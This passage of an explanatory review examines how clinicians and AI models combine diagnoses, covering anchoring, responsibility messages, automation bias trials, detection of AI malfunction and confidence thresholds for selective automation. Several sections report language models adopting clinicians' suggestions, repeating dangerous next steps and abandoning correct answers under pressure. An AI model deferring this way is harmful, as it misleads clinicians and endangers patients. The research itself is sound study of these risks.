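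The AI-first group scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that a clinician would act on. The difference was 8.9 points (1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point on the four-point scale. This was a secondary outcome with a wide interval, and the groups differed in more than order. Clinicians in the AI-second group had to answer twice, six of them did not follow the instructions on every case, and the system failed to display the synthesis in 10% of that group's cases.

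The AI-second group wrote down an answer first, so Everett and colleagues could measure how it changed. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12, or 8%. Eleven of those 12 fell by one point. Since 61 first answers already had full marks, about 60% of the answers that could improve did so. The same count is impossible for the AI-first group, because there is no record of what those clinicians would have written without the AI. A hospital that adopted the AI-first order would therefore lose an easy way to notice when the AI misleads its staff, unless clinicians still wrote down their own opinion first in a sample of cases.

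Both groups scored two to five points below the AI alone, compared with a gap of 16 points in the first Goh trial. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the smaller gap, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. This is plausible, but their clinicians also had more experience with such tools, and no group used ordinary ChatGPT for comparison.

### Anchoring in both directions

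Anchoring on the AI's answer may have helped the clinicians who saw it first. The AI averaged 87% and the clinicians 75%, so a pull towards the AI's answer was usually in the right direction. If the AI were weaker than the clinicians, the same pull would lower their scores. Everett and colleagues suggest that anchoring occurred but did not measure it in their clinicians.

Other research fits the idea that an AI has less influence when its opinion comes second. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), Peng Liu and colleagues analysed 52 clinical studies and found larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. Outside medicine, *First Impressions* (2026) found that people agreed more with an AI summary of user reviews if they saw it before the reviews. A summary shown afterwards often didn't change their opinion. An AI with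 less influence also does less harm when it is wrong, which is the usual argument for having clinicians form their own view first.

People who answer first can anchor on their own answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten datasets from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos, and found that people tended to keep their own answer when the AI disagreed. They switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

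An AI that sees a clinician's opinion first can also anchor on it. Everett and colleagues sampled 58 cases, 29 in which the clinician went first and 29 in which the AI did, and checked whether the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, but in only 3% when the AI did. The AI hadn't seen the clinician's list when it went first, so most of the agreement in the other group probably came from the AI adopting what it had read. For next steps, complete overlap was 52% when the clinician went first and 24% when the AI did. The difference in diagnoses is too large to dismiss, although the sample is small and covers only two of the six vignettes.

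The instruction to analyse the case independently did not prevent this. A language model generates its answer from all the text in the conversation, including text it is told to set aside. Everett and colleagues also point to training that rewards answers people like, since people tend to like agreement.

This undermines the synthesis, which is meant to compare two separate opinions. If a clinician suggests pneumonia and the AI repeats it, the table marks pneumonia as the choice of both. The clinician may then count the same evidence twice, as in the model by Amin and colleagues.

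### How far a clinician can steer an AI

Several members of the same team then measured how this steering affects accuracy. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published cases to eight models. They ran some models at several levels of reasoning effort, which made 21 versions in all. Each version analysed the cases without any suggestions, then with an expert's list of possible diagnoses, and then with a misleading list that left out the correct one.

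With the expert's list, the correct diagnosis appeared in the AI's own list 20.4 percentage points more often on average. The expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, so an AI could improve by copying it. With the misleading list, the correct diagnosis appeared 5.4 points less often on average, but the drop varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

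The misleading clinician also proposed harmful next steps, which expert raters sorted by severity. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that the raters thought could cause death. Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%. Newer models may be even harder to steer, but a hospital can't infer this from how accurate a model is when working alone.

The discussion stage has a similar weakness. Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue with each AI, sometimes for the correct diagnosis and sometimes for a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o gave up a wrong answer for the right one every time, but it also gave up a right answer for the wrong one 97% of the time, so its final agreement was almost worthless as evidence that the clinician was right. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 were too hard to persuade. They gave up right answers only 6% to 7% of the time,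 but accepted valid corrections only 26% to 28% of the time.

A misleading list of diagnoses from a clinician reduced GPT-5's rate of including the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Lopez and colleagues closed that gap by adding a sentence to the prompt in which the clinician admitted to being unsure. Clinicians who are wrong often don't feel unsure, so a hospital could not rely on them to add the sentence. An interface might add it to every message, since it did not reduce the benefit of an expert's list. However, the sentence did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

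### Keeping the two opinions separate

The debate over who should go first combines two choices: when the clinician sees the AI's opinion and whether the AI sees the clinician's. A clinic can have its doctors commit to an answer first and still give the AI only the patient's file. In the Everett trial, the AI's opinion in the AI-second group was not independent because the clinicians pasted the case and their answers into the same conversation. They could have kept it independent by asking for the AI's analysis before sharing their answers, then requesting the synthesis separately. Lopez and colleagues similarly recommend that easily influenced models produce their diagnoses before the clinician enters any reasoning.

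Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose a *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which the first person doesn't have to judge the AI's advice. That person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers calculated the tree's results from existing data rather than running a live experiment. It was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall.

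The gain comes from the disagreements. Out of 1,000 cases, there were about 210 in which the AI was right and the first person wrong. People who received the AI's advice accepted it in 34% of these, or 71 cases, while the second person in the tree sided with the AI in 71%, or 149. In another 130 cases or so, the AI was wrong and the first person right. People with advice kept the right answer in 104 of these, but the second person chose it in only 61. The tree therefore gains 78 correct answers and loses 43. (The resulting advantage of 35 per 1,000 is a little below the overall figure because these are rounded averages across very different tasks.)

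So the tree does better only because the AI is right in most disagreements. The tree would do worse than ordinary advice on unusual patients for whom the AI is usually wrong. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A hospital diagnosis is seldom a choice between two options, so two doctors and an AI could give three different answers, leaving no majority.

### Changing who is responsible

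*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports an online experiment with licensed physicians in China that kept the order of opinions fixed and varied what the physicians were told about responsibility. Each physician diagnosed ten short vignettes adapted from the national licensing examination and rated their confidence. They then saw a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2. If the AI's diagnosis differed from their own, they could revise their answer and rate their confidence again.

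All four groups followed this procedure with the same AI. The ISRCTN registry entry, *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), describes what each group learned about responsibility:

- **Full:** the doctor alone is responsible for the final diagnosis and its consequences.
- **Equal:** the doctor and the AI share responsibility equally.
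- **Dynamic:** a reminder of responsibility appears when the doctor and the AI disagree, and prompts the doctor to check and reconsider before deciding.
- **Control:** no message about responsibility.

Liu and Wu analysed 24 physicians in each group, after excluding nine who failed attention checks. They measured calibration as the gap between a doctor's confidence and accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1, so a smaller gap means better calibration.

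| Group | Final accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling doctors that they bore full responsibility made no clear difference compared with the control group. Telling them that responsibility was equal made their calibration much worse and may have lowered their accuracy, although the 9.6-point drop could be due to chance. The dynamic reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) and improved calibration. The control group also had GPT-5.2's advice, so these figures measure the effect of the messages, not the benefit of using AI.

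The equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and revised their answers at similar rates, both more often than the control group, yet their final accuracy differed by 22 points. How often doctors revise their answers is evidently a poor guide to whether the revisions are good. Liu and Wu suspect that doctors in the equal group left part of the thinking to the AI, but they did not measure how responsible the doctors felt. They also give no score for GPT-5.2 alone, so it is hard to tell whether the equal group accepted bad advice or rejected good advice.

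The dynamic message combined a mention of responsibility with a request that the doctor check the diagnosis again. The request alone might have worked just as well, but no group received only the request. This matters for a hospital deciding what to copy, because an on-screen reminder is much easier to introduce than a new division of liability.

The calibration result is also odd. A doctor who has a 70% chance of being right on each of ten cases, and knows it, will still show an average gap of about 0.11, because the number of correct answers varies by luck. To get the gap down to 0.04, doctors would have to be nearly certain which of their answers were right. That seems unlikely for doctors who got more than a quarter of the cases wrong, so the figure needs replication before anyone relies on it.

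The experiment also differed from clinical practice. The whole session, including the questionnaire, took about ten minutes, whereas clinicians in the Everett trial spent more than ten minutes on each case. Doctors read on a screen that they had "full responsibility", but no patient could be harmed and no doctor could be sued. Liu and Wu publicly recorded their plan before collecting data, but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. They warn that doctors might start to ignore the reminders after seeing them many times.

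Real responsibility may affect doctors differently. General practice trainees in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, agreed that they could not pass medical responsibility to a language model, but said they felt some relief when it supported them. Legal liability does not necessarily push doctors to think independently either. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation. A doctor who knows this has a reason to accept the AI's answer even after reaching a different one.

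## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

Clinicians who review an AI's answers protect patients only if they notice the wrong ones. Most trials can't show whether they do, because they compare average scores with and without the AI. If doctors get 75% of cases right alone and the AI gets 95% right, doctors who accept every AI answer without checking it will also score 95%, and the trial will look like a success for human review.

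An average improvement can also hide answers that the AI made worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students diagnosed cases before and after using an AI. Their accuracy rose overall, but 26 students got worse while 65 improved. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had made their diagnoses more accurate.

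To measure how many of an AI's errors reviewers fix, researchers need cases where the AI is wrong, and an accurate AI makes few errors. If it is right 95% of the time, only about a quarter of doctors who each work through six vignettes will see any. Researchers therefore take cases with known answers, replace the AI's correct advice with wrong advice in some of them, and record how often people follow the wrong advice.

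*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment of this kind by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than this, so the experiment shows how vulnerable radiologists are to a wrong suggestion but doesn't estimate how many patients an AI would harm.

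Clinicians also miss mistakes that nobody planted. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-tracing readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

A third method is to have the same people work with and without the AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors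 larger. This rate depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how readily experts follow it, so it isn't comparable with the mammography results, which cover only cases where the AI's advice was wrong.

### Physicians trained to question AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who could choose whether to consult a language model. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

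They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using their usual resources and, if they wished, written recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

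| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three vignettes on which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole loss fell on the other three, where the physicians offered flawed advice would have chosen the right diagnosis about 62% of the time. That would be a drop of nearly 30 points, though they would still have diagnosed most of those cases correctly. Some may never have seen the errors, since only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

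As Sánchez points out, the trial shows that training did not prevent the harm, but it can't show whether training reduced it, because every participant had taken the course. The trial, registered as Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify* (2025), also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. It was worse if physicians alone would have scored 80%, but if they would have scored 65%, even advice that was wrong half the time helped. An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include a group without AI among 60 similarly trained physicians in Pakistan, but only a comparison within the same trial could settle the question.

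### A bias towards machines, or just bad information?

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who reads a false statement in a textbook, or hears one from a respected colleague, will also make more mistakes. The International AI Safety Report (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. A low score after bad advice doesn't establish that the doctor discounted such information.

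To separate the two explanations, a trial would need to give doctors the same wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. If doctors followed it more often when they thought it came from an AI, that belief would itself be affecting their decisions. Comparing them with a group that received no advice would show how much damage the wrong advice did, and recording what each doctor looked up would show whether those who trusted the AI checked less.

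Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already run the labelling part of this test. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the participants were told it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

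Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points among the radiologists and 38 among the other physicians, and labelling the advice as an AI's made no significant difference in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no better at resisting it. A hospital therefore can't assume that staff who are sceptical of an AI will catch its mistakes.

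Radiologists received wrong advice on two cases. About 28% got both cases right, and another 28% got both wrong. Gaube and colleagues call the second group "susceptible", but two cases are too few to show that a particular radiologist is especially susceptible. From these figures, radiologists got about half of the answers right overall. If every radiologist had an even chance on each case, 25% would get both right and 25% both wrong, which is close to the observed split. The same calculation roughly fits the other physicians, 42% of whom got both wrong, so these results provide little evidence that a hospital could identify susceptible doctors and retrain them.

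A follow-up by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used only correct advice. Physicians did slightly better when they believed the advice came from an AI, but the difference of 3 to 4 points was not significant within either group of specialists. Together, the two experiments favour Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Doctors seem to follow written advice to a similar degree whoever they think wrote it, although neither experiment could rule out a modest effect of the label.

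However, labels don't capture every difference between an AI and a colleague. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software may show its advice first and on every case. A doctor with no special trust in machines could still accept many more wrong opinions from software than from colleagues.

Some experiments compare wrong AI output with no AI. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Readers may have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing was there. The study was small and had an artificially high share of AI errors, but it suggests that people can do worse with a flawed AI than alone.

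The same happened in a simpler, non-medical task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which people classified patterns of dark and light cells. On patterns where the AI's recommendation was wrong, participants made errors 4% of the time without the AI and 35% of the time with it. Telling people beforehand that the AI could be wrong, without identifying which recommendations to doubt, reduced the 35% only to 32%.

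### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) describe a second trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations, and the other half also saw a two-part warning, or "nudge," about each case.

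The first part was a line at the top of the panel giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The second was a numerical rating and a coloured signal for the particular recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the signal worked as follows:

1. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
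2. The system averages the three ratings.
3. The signal is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90% and the three models gave ratings of 95%, 90% and 70%, the average would be 85% and the physician would see the color red.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This average combines vignettes with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't establish that they became better at catching errors. If the whole benefit came from the three flawed vignettes, scores on those rose by about 15 points. But a gain of 20 points on the flawed vignettes and a loss of 5 on the sound ones would produce almost the same average, and the nudge could then lower overall performance at a hospital whose AI was usually right. Separate results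 for flawed and sound vignettes would show whether the nudge improved scores on one and reduced them on the other.

The word "nudge" also understates the intervention. A red light gives the physician new information, in effect a second opinion from three other reviewers, and the benefit may have come from that rather than from greater vigilance. Including a group that saw only the line about average accuracy would help separate the two effects.

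Planted errors may also be unusually easy for models to detect. The researchers altered ChatGPT-5.1's answers and then had GPT-5.1, among other models, rate them, so GPT-5.1 could detect an error simply because it would have answered differently. A model is more likely to rate its own mistakes highly, and other models trained on similar material may also rate them highly. The traffic light might then show orange or green in the cases where a doctor most needs a red one. Testing it on naturally occurring errors would show how much of the 7.6 points would remain in a clinic.

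### Making people think before they accept an answer

Another approach is to make people think harder without telling them which answers to doubt. Medicine has long used *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts a quick judgment so that the person has to reason about it. A doctor might have to complete a checklist, pause before making a diagnosis or explicitly rule out an alternative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people form a general impression of how good the AI is and rarely examine each recommendation and its explanation.

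In one experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and pick a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation, and in some cases a statement of its confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it.

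| Found the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people had lost by following a wrong AI. But it did not clearly raise overall accuracy, because participants also seem to have followed the AI a little less often when it was right. Forcing appears from the table to have lowered their accuracy on those questions by about 5 points. None of the three designs was clearly better than the others.

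Forcing also takes effort. Participants tended to do worse on cases the AI got wrong when they liked and trusted the system more, and forcing mostly benefited people who enjoy demanding mental work. Effort also affects whether people correct the errors they notice. The International AI Safety Report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra work. An interface that lets a doctor accept a draft with one click but requires a paragraph to reject it would also discourage corrections.

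### An AI that gets worse during the shift

A deployed AI can get worse, for instance after a software fault or a change in the recordings it receives, and the clinician using it is often supposed to catch the problem. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a failure with 48 participants. The paper describes them as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

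Participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They first read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests. Its actual accuracy fell over four blocks of ten recordings. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, and the screen showed sound waves from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

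| AI's accuracy | AI's errors in ten recordings | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 false alarm | 81.5% |
| 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Above 60%, but below unaided accuracy |
| 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Above 50%, but below unaided accuracy |
| 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58.3%, also below unaided accuracy |

In the first block, participants did worse than the AI, so they must have overruled at least 9.5% of its correct answers. In the last block, the AI's advice was always wrong. Participants corrected 58.3% of its errors and accepted the other 41.7%, so their judgment provided some protection. But from the second block onwards, they would have done better without the AI.

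Few realised that anything had changed. When asked afterwards about their experience, 6 of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said they had noticed a change when asked directly.

Half the participants had to classify each recording and rate their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, as in one of the designs Buçinca and colleagues tested. Schlicker and colleagues expected this group to catch more errors. It did no better overall, and in the last block it scored 52.1%, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and widely spread scores, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about −2 to 27 points, so the experiment is better evidence that answering first didn't help than that it did harm. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, however, describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred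 more to an AI if they saw its recommendation first.

The failure is still striking, because these participants had already recorded their own answers. In the last block, participants could disagree with the AI only when they were right, so everyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one.

### Why thinking first may not be enough

Schlicker and colleagues found a possible explanation in the confidence ratings. In the group that answered first, unaided accuracy stayed about the same across the four blocks, but confidence in unaided answers fell, sooner than trust in the AI did. Participants who kept disagreeing with the AI seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. The researchers treat this explanation as tentative, but such self-doubt would have been reasonable given what participants had been told.

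Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly and believes that the AI gets 96% right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the AI will be right in about 89% of their disagreements, so a doctor who wants to be accurate should usually defer to it. This is true even if the doctor answers first. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, however, it is right in only 25% of disagreements, and deferring makes the doctor less accurate. The doctor needs to know that the AI has deteriorated, but the procedure never showed participants the correct answers.

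The only clue before the last block was that disagreements became more frequent. This doctor would disagree with the AI on about 3 recordings in the first block, 4 or 5 in the second and 5 in the third. Over ten recordings, that increase could easily be luck, or the later recordings could be harder. In the last block, disagreements would jump to 7 or 8, but by then the doctor might have lost confidence. The experiment also compressed the decline into one sitting. A slower decline in a hospital would be harder to notice, though clinicians would see more cases.

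The meal task was different because participants could check the AI's work by looking. The AI's mistakes came from failing to recognise an ingredient, and the screen listed the ingredients it had recognised. Someone who compared the photograph with this list could see that the rice was missing from the list. Forcing people to slow down helped because the evidence of the mistake was already on the screen. A doctor who is unsure whether a faint sound is a murmur can replay the recording, but will hear the same ambiguous sound.

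Diagnosis from a written case falls between these two. A doctor can check a claim about a drug dose in a reference book, but checking a whole diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped more in tasks such as mammography, where it marks a spot the radiologist can inspect, than in open-ended diagnosis. For heart sounds, an ultrasound scan could provide the missing evidence by showing the valves directly, but ordering one for every patient would defeat the purpose of a quick screening test.

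Since individual clinicians may not notice a malfunction, Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor an AI's output for shifts, such as a sudden rise in the share of patients it marks as abnormal. In their experiment, the AI marked 6 of the first 10 recordings as abnormal and 7 of the next 10. One doctor would learn little from that increase, but a monitoring team could recognise a similar increase across thousands of recordings as a change in the AI's output. However, the share doesn't reliably show how serious a failure is, because false alarms and missed abnormalities cancel out. In the third block, the AI marked 6 recordings as abnormal, the same number as in the first, although its accuracy had fallen from 90% to 50%. In the last block, it marked the correct number, 5, but every answer was wrong. To measure failures like these, the hospital would have to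 compare the AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses.

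## Can an AI decide which cases a person needs to see?

If clinicians miss many of an AI's errors and spoil some of its correct answers, having them review every case may waste their time and lower accuracy. Selective automation tries to reserve their attention for cases in which they would fix more answers than they spoil. It works as follows:

1. The AI answers each case and gives a confidence score.
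2. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the AI's answer stands.
3. If it doesn't, a person decides, with or without seeing the AI's answer.

A confidence score can be a rating the model generates, the probability it assigns to its answer, or the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. The developer calibrates the score on cases with known answers. AI systems that escalate prescriptions to a doctor and research agents that pause when confidence is low use the same idea of referring uncertain cases to a person.

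### Where to set the threshold

The AI should settle a case if its answers at that level of confidence are right more often than the person's would be. To compare the two, a clinic could test its AI and a doctor separately on 1,000 files with known diagnoses.

| AI's confidence | Files | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 400 | 392 (98%) | 368 (92%) |
| 90% | 250 | 225 (90%) | 220 (88%) |
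| 80% | 150 | 120 (80%) | 126 (84%) |
| 65% | 120 | 78 (65%) | 96 (80%) |
| 50% | 80 | 40 (50%) | 60 (75%) |
| All files | 1,000 | 855 (85.5%) | 870 (87.0%) |

The AI does better in the top two rows and the doctor does better in the other three, so the threshold should go between 80% and 90%. With that threshold, the AI decides 650 files and gets 617 right, and the doctor reads the other 350 and gets 282 right. Together they get 899 right, more than either would alone, even though they never discuss a case and the doctor reads only about a third of the files.

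The clinic has to set the threshold by comparing the AI's accuracy with the doctor's on files near the threshold. If it compared their overall averages, it would set the threshold too low. With a threshold of 65%, the AI would settle 920 files and get 88.6% of them right, which is higher than the doctor's overall 87.0%. But the total number of correct results would fall to 875, because the doctor is more accurate than the AI on the 270 files that the lower threshold adds.

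Published results often give only the average accuracy of the accepted answers. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), answers with a score above 0.53 are 95% accurate and cover 62% of the workload, while accepting every answer gives 81% accuracy. If the score is calibrated, an answer scoring just above 0.53 has only about an even chance of being right. By these figures, the AI gets about 58% of the remaining answers right, so the final accuracy depends heavily on how well people handle those.

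A weak AI leaves nearly all cases to people. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) reports a test on hospital records in which the system was right about only 34.8% of patient encounters. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, it was right about 93% of the encounters that passed, but only 3% did.

The clinic in the example should also consider the doctor's time. If it let the AI settle the files in the 80% row as well, it would make 6 more mistakes and save the doctor 150 readings, or 25 readings per mistake. In general, the AI should settle a case when a > h − c, where a and h are the AI's and the doctor's accuracy at that confidence level, and c is the burden of one reading as a fraction of the harm of one mistake. For the 80% row, letting the AI settle the files and having the doctor read them are equally good when c is 0.04.

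*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a more general rule. It chooses the threshold that minimises the sum of three terms: the expected harm from the AI's unreviewed errors, the harm from errors that remain after human review, and the weighted cost of that review. The threshold must also satisfy preset risk limits, and if none does, the system should not process cases by itself. The paper requires developers to choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another, because the threshold that looks best on the first set may do so partly by luck. The rule is theoretical, and measuring its terms would require a study with human reviewers.

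The clinic should also require more confidence to let the AI clear a patient than to let it order a routine test, because some mistakes do more harm than others.

### Predicting how well people will do

The doctor's column in the table is harder to fill in than the AI's, because a doctor's accuracy may change after seeing the AI's prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured this effect in a fact-checking experiment (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025, revised August 2026). Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false, and could search the web. GPT-4o, without web access, gave a calibrated probability that each statement was true.

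Agarwal and colleagues define V(x) as the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability x that it is true. For example, V(0.8) is people's accuracy on statements the AI gives an 80% chance of being true. The AI alone would call all those statements true and be right 80% of the time. At x = 0.2, it would call them all false and again be right 80% of the time, so its accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x.

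To estimate V, they showed the AI's probability to 1,501 American adults, each of whom judged 30 statements. They then estimated accuracy at each value of x from the results for statements with similar values. When the AI was completely unsure (x = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. But when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by following the AI, so the rule is to automate those cases and give people the rest. People and the AI had nearly the same overall accuracy, 73.5% and 73.3%, so comparing those averages would not have revealed where each did better.

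If people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are shown, the curve can also predict the results of untested arrangements. Suppose the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people judge the rest without seeing individual predictions. They know only that 57% of the statements they receive are true, so their predicted accuracy is V(0.57), or 64%. Combining this with the AI's accuracy on the automated cases gives a predicted overall accuracy of 74.8%.

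Agarwal and colleagues tested five such predictions on 2,000 new participants.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI settles confident cases, people see its prediction on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI settles confident cases, people judge the rest without its prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People judge every case and see the AI's prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
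| People judge every case and see one of three broad predictions | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People judge every case without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The close match in the top two rows is weaker evidence for the predictions, because participants judged only the cases left for people. The researchers calculated the AI's share of the result from its known accuracy and used the same figure in both the prediction and the measurement. The largest miss was for people without AI, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements the AI is confident about are also somewhat easier for people, which the curve doesn't take into account.

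Showing people the AI's prediction raised accuracy by about 3.5 points when they judged every case. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people judged only the rest, showing its prediction added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The AI is unsure about those remaining cases, and it helps people little to learn that it gives a statement a 55% chance of being true. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that an ideal statistical combination of people's judgments and the AI's would reach only 75.3%, so a better way of combining them would have gained very little.

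People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. This only slightly affected the quality of their own information. Their overconfidence did more damage, as 16% of the statements they rated as certainly true were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weight the AI's prediction properly would add only 0.1. They contrast this with an earlier study of professional radiologists, who gave too little weight to the AI but were not overconfident in themselves. A hospital would therefore need to estimate V for its own staff.

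The more accurate the AI is, the fewer cases are worth sending to people. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search classified 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself. Applying the same V to its predictions, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best policy would send people 13.9% of statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. The gain over full automation would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people judged every statement with Sol's prediction shown, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than Sol's alone. These figures assume that people would respond to Sol as participants responded to GPT-4o in 2024, since nobody repeated the experiment with the newer model.

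### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

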